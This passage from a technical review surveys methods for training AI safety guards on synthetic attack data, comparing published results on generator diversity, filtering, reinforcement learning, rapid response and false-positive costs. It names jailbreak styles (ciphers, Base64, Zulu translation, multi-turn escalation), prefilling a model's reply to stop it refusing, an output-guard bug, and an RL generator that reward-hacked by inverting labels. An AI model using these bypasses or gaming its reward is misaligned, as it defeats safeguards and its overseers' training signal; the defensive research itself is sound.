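c + (1 − c) · m^K

of all styles. If c is 0.1 and m is 0.5, one generator misses 55% of styles, five miss 13%, and 74 miss 10%. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first few models, and no number of generators can push the total below c.

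Nobody seems to have measured c for attack styles. It may well be large, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to the same open-ended request. But Schaffelder and Gatt got clearly better training data from four models than from one. *SingGuard-NSFA* doesn't compare guards trained on data from different numbers of generators. A maker could get a partial answer by labelling the examples by style and counting, for each model family, the styles that no other family wrote. If the count is close to zero for most families, those families are adding more examples but little variety in style.

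Ant Group tested how much the second round of generation helped. It nearly doubled the requests in the training data, from about 485,000 to 935,000, but raised the largest guard's F1 by only 0.25 points on Ant Group's own test and 1.06 points on the outside material. The gains may be small because generators seeded with their own output mostly produce more of what they already write.

### Generating around existing examples

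Another way to reduce repetition is to control where new examples fall relative to old ones. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for doing this, developed at the bank Capital One.

In the first stage, they convert an existing harmful prompt to an embedding and feed it to a modified Llama 3.1 8B, along with the name of the harm category. They have trained this model to write text whose embedding is close to the one it is given. Since the embedding doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the prompt exactly, the model writes something similar but new.

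In the second stage, Mixtral 8x7B rewrites the examples according to a list of permitted changes. A program rejects any rewrite whose embedding is too close to its source's. Another model checks that the rewrite still belongs to the same category and includes at least one permitted change. If a rewrite fails, the checking model explains why and Mixtral tries again.

Rad and colleagues started with 600 real examples per category from each of two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard. They added 600 examples per category from the first stage and 1,200 from the second, then trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the overall F1 scores.

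| Training data | BeaverTails, ModernBERT | BeaverTails, RoBERTa | WildGuard, ModernBERT | WildGuard, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Plus first stage | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Plus both stages | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Plus both stages, second stage unchecked | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The full method raised F1 by 9 to 12 points. The last row uses as much text as the row above it but includes rewrites that failed the checks, and in one case the result was worse than stopping after the first stage.

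It is less clear that the method fills sparse regions. The first stage, which produced more than half of the gain in every column, targets the embeddings of existing examples. The second moves each rewrite away from its source but doesn't check whether the rewrite lands among other examples. Rad and colleagues also didn't try adding another 600 real examples per category, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Their test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar attacks.

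To target a gap, someone could choose embeddings in an empty region and have the first-stage model write text for them. But a region can be empty because attackers have no use for it, and embeddings reflect topics better than attack styles.

The method takes only about 15 hours of GPU time, but it still needs a model that will write malicious text. Rad and colleagues chose Mixtral because safety-trained models like Llama 3 were less effective at this in their early tests.

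Their measures of variety also suggest a side effect. For BeaverTails, the average sentence grew from 14 words to 26, and the estimated reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. Rad and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if real attackers write short, plain messages, a guard gains little from training on elaborate ones.

### Making synthetic text resemble real traffic

Fence, a method from Lakara and colleagues, addresses this mismatch. A second model sees one real query and one synthetic one, guesses which is real, and explains why. A third model then uses the explanations to revise the generator's prompt. The cycle repeats until revisions stop helping or it reaches a set limit.

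Macro F1 rose substantially for both prompt injection and off-topic queries. But accuracy on off-topic queries rose only from 73% to 76%, and a guard that labeled everything safe would have scored 77%.

A flaw in the comparison may limit how much Fence can improve coverage. All the real queries were harmless and all the synthetic ones were attacks, so the second model could tell them apart by looking for harm. When Lakara and colleagues let the second model's prompt change along with the generator's, a single revision turned it into instructions for separating safe queries from unsafe ones, so they kept the second model's prompt fixed.

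Even with a fixed prompt, the cycle only contains examples of how harmless customers write, so it has no information about how attackers phrase things. It can make an attack sound like a message from a bank's customer, which is useful if attackers are customers or imitate them, but it could also reward milder attacks, since those look more like the real queries. Adding a few dozen real attacks to the comparison would address both problems, if the maker has them.

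Ilin and colleagues, at Apple, got a similar benefit by filtering. Their guard's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.56 when they used a million generated variations on existing queries, and 0.79 when they kept only those whose embeddings were close to real validation examples. In a related experiment, 100,000 synthetic examples gave a score of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for a million. The real examples came from ToxicChat itself, so the filter probably favoured text that resembled the test data.

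GRAID's second stage discards examples that are too close to existing ones, while Apple's filter discards those that are too far away. Both can be useful because they address different problems. Apple's filter helps when the generator writes ordinary attacks in an unnatural way. If applied to every example, though, it would also discard a rare attack style for which the maker has no real examples. Exempting examples written to fill a known gap would make more sense.

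### Training the generator against the guard

A generator can also be trained on examples the guard handles poorly. Ilin and colleagues measured how badly a 300-million-parameter guard did on each of its training examples. They dropped the worst 20%, which were probably mislabelled, and kept the remaining examples that were harder than average. They then fine-tuned an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model on these, used it to write 10,000 new examples, and trained the guard again.

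They also tried training the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the guard was more wrong. The table shows the results on ToxicChat.

| Training data for the guard | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus examples after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus examples after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

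Fine-tuning on hard examples improved AUPRC, so the guard got better at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but F1 fell. F1 depends on the score threshold the guard uses to label text harmful. The new examples had probably shifted the guard's scores, in which case a new threshold might recover the loss. The second round of reinforcement learning left both measures worse than at the start.

Reading the output revealed that the generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. This earned a high reward because the guard classified the text correctly and so disagreed with the intended label, but training on such mislabeled examples teaches the guard the wrong answers. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator's output collapsed into repeated symbols and fragments of code.

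An independent labeller could prevent the mislabelling by withholding the reward whenever a text doesn't match its intended label. OpenAI's GPT-Red had comparable safeguards, with automatic checks on each attack and a reward that depended on whether the attack worked. But even a well-designed reward only steers the generator towards attacks it can find by trial and error. Ilin and colleagues' guard remained weak on OpenAI's moderation test. They suspect the test covers harm categories missing from their training data, and the search for hard examples evidently didn't add those categories.

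### Logs, paid attackers and expert writers

The remaining gaps contain things no generator would produce, so the examples have to come from people. Logs of real use are the most direct source because they record what attackers send. *WildTeaming at Scale* found a great many tactics in chat logs, invented by ordinary users who weren't paid to do so.

The main problem with training on real conversations is privacy. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical details, confessions and an employer's secrets, and a guard maker may have no permission to train on them. For the pool of harmless examples in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's team collected data from contractors rather than use customers' conversations. Contractors can supply harmless conversations easily enough, but they are a poor substitute for people with a real reason to attack.

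A maker can reduce the privacy risk by using customers' messages to help define a new disguise without adding their text to the training set, as Sangfor's rewriting rules allow. This works less well for a new harm category, because the generator then imitates the content of the examples.

Paid attackers raise fewer privacy problems but cost more. For its contest, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour or $840 a report, not counting its own staff and computing costs.

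The hourly figure is low partly because Anthropic paid only for successful attacks, up to $15,000 per report, so many hours earned nothing. This encourages people to concentrate on whatever pays, and the most successful contestants mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded the answers. All the contestants also worked on the same ten questions, so the contest was better at finding attack styles than harm categories.

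People can find faults that have nothing to do with training data. One report of an apparent universal jailbreak was traced to a software error that synthetic data would not have revealed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output guard had flagged a reply.

Experts can write examples when the generator lacks the knowledge to do so. Specialists created the taxonomy behind Apple's guard, and human testers wrote the first examples for each category, paying special attention to borderline cases. Language models then expanded these into a much larger set. A hypothetical expert who charges $100 an hour and takes 20 minutes per example would cost about $33,000 for 1,000 examples, so it makes sense to have experts write only the seeds. There seems to be no published test of how much expert-written seeds improve a guard compared with generated ones.

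### Rapid response

A maker can also wait for a new attack to appear and then react quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this requires. They used six known attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over several messages, and prompts filled with many examples of harmful replies. For each strategy, they took as few as one successful attack and had Llama 3.1 70B write 1,000 variations. They prompted the model to summarize the strategy and then apply it to a different harmful goal, and they wrote the start of its reply so that it wouldn't refuse.

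Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the variations. With one observed attack per strategy, attack success fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code in place of the ciphers in the training data. They set the threshold so that the guard would block about as many requests as before. They also had a model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the observed strategies but much less well on the altered versions.

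The number of variations mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them, which is encouraging for makers with a modest model. Copying a style from an example is much easier than inventing one, and it largely avoids repetition problems because the examples are meant to share a style.

Later systems have tried to automate the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when it encounters unfamiliar attacks. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, though some attacks took up to 38. Requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu were among the harder attacks. The guard may not be able to read Base64 or Zulu, and a few more examples won't teach it to.

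*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining a detector on its own labels, because repeatedly paying people to label new data is expensive. The detector may label an attack as harmless and then be trained on that mistake. The paper also introduces a benchmark of timestamped jailbreaks and user requests, so researchers can at least test how well a detector performs as attacks change.

Sangfor's system provides the best evidence from live use. According to Ming and colleagues, adapting the guard to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 threats without staff having to take over.

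However, rapid response begins only after somebody notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can detect harmful replies that got through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new attack arrives 200 times a day, and that the maker takes 20 days to notice it and seven to retrain the guard. About 5,400 attacks will get through. Cutting the retraining time to one day reduces this to 4,200, only 22% fewer. Noticing the attack in five days, while still taking seven to retrain, would reduce it to 2,400, less than half the original total.

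The delay in rapid response matters less when a few people discover an attack and thousands copy it, since a quick fix stops most of the copies. For chemical weapons, one attacker with a complete set of answers may be enough to cause serious harm, so rapid response can't replace broad coverage from the start.

### The price of wider coverage

Adding harmful examples tends to make a guard flag more text, harmless as well as harmful. Ant Group's classifiers can extend an existing guard without retraining the whole model. When its engineers added them to Llama Guard 3, recall on the outside test rose from 87% to 97%, but the published precision figures imply that the share of harmless examples wrongly flagged also rose, from about 51% to 64%.

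Ant Group's own guard shows the same weakness. On its purpose-built test, the largest version missed 1.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless requests. On the outside test, it missed 2.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged about a third of harmless requests. The harmless examples there were probably harder than usual, because they came from datasets about attacks and counted as harmless only after a vote by seven models. Still, most of the loss on unfamiliar data was in false alarms, which recall doesn't measure.

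The usual remedy is to add harmless near-matches, which share a topic or form with an attack but have a legitimate purpose. These can also help a guard catch more attacks. A guard scores each text and blocks those above a threshold, which its maker sets so that the guard blocks only a small share of harmless text. If the guard has trained on harmful chemistry but no harmless chemistry, it will give an ordinary question about cleaning products a high score. The maker then has to raise the threshold to let such questions through, and some attacks fall below it. Training on near-matches lowers the scores of those questions, so the maker can lower the threshold again.

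An experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that synthetic data generated from a policy of harmless subjects makes guards much more robust. Anthropic's team trained guards on a fixed pool of harmless conversations, with and without the synthetic data. Adding it improved robustness by over 40%.

Near-matches may not account for the whole gain, because the harmless policy also covered more distant subjects. The team divided that policy into harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons. The guard was supposed to let the last group through. Removing any one group made the guards worse, especially the output guard, and no single group mattered most for both guards. A guard apparently needs examples of several kinds of content that fall outside what it should block.

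Anthropic's prototype in the contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Guards built with the later method for the same broad range of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% and stopped more of the contestants' attacks when the team replayed them. The comparison somewhat favors the newer guards, since the contestants couldn't adapt to them. The team also changed the thresholds and augmentation as well as the harmless data, so near-matches account for only part of the improvement.

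Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. The guard for chemical weapons raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations. At an invented attack rate of one conversation in 10,000, a guard that catches 95% of attacks would stop 95 per million conversations and block about 40 harmless conversations for each attack stopped. These mistakes mainly affect people with an interest in chemistry. The guards blocked an additional 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and 26% of the questions in a very difficult chemistry test. Larger guards made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness.

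The right share of near-matches depends on whether the maker is adding a new harm category or a new disguise. For a new harm category, Sangfor's system uses only near-matches as the harmless examples, so that the guard can't succeed by recognizing the topic. For a new disguise, near-matches make up 20% to 30% of the harmless examples, and the rest are plain requests in the same disguise. Before training, the system also runs the existing guard on the new batch and shifts the batch towards whichever error is more common, missed attacks or blocked harmless requests. Ming and colleagues found that reversing this adjustment made the updated guard worse.

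Near-matches can go wrong when they are too close to the forbidden material, as they were in Anthropic's automated red-teaming data, so people need to check the policy boundary before a generator writes thousands of examples on either side of it.

### Causes and remedies

The evidence is strongest for attacks that somebody has already observed and weakest for gaps in knowledge.

| Cause | Remedy | Best measured effect | Missing evidence |
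|---|---|---|---|
| The generator refuses | Start its reply, use an unrestricted model, or add other generators | Starting the reply raised one model's yield from 13% to 97% | Guards trained on data from models that differ only in refusal training |
| The generator repeats itself | Use several generators, list styles by name, or check the distance between examples; activation steering has mixed results | Controlled generation with checks raised F1 by 9 to 12 points | How much each extra generator adds, and whether more real data would do as well |
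| The generator lacks knowledge | Supply documents, expert-written seeds or observed examples | With about 30 examples per threat, Sangfor could update its guard within a day | Whether expert-written seeds produce better guards |
| Nobody has listed the style | Search logs, pay attackers, or respond rapidly | One observed attack per strategy cut success by 99.6%, and by 93.6% on altered versions | How many attacks go unnoticed, and for how long |
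| Synthetic text looks unlike real traffic | Have a model compare the two, or filter by closeness to real examples | Macro F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.92 on prompt injection | The same comparison with real attacks included |
| Quality checks discard difficult attacks | Keep the rejected attacks and retest them on newer models | None | Any test of this remedy |
| The guard can't see the harm in the text it receives | Let it read the request and reply together | Serious vulnerabilities per query fell by about half | A guard of the same size that reads only the reply |
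| Wider coverage causes false alarms | Add harmless near-matches and other harmless subjects | Synthetic harmless data improved robustness by over 40% | The effect of near-matches alone, tested outside chemical weapons |
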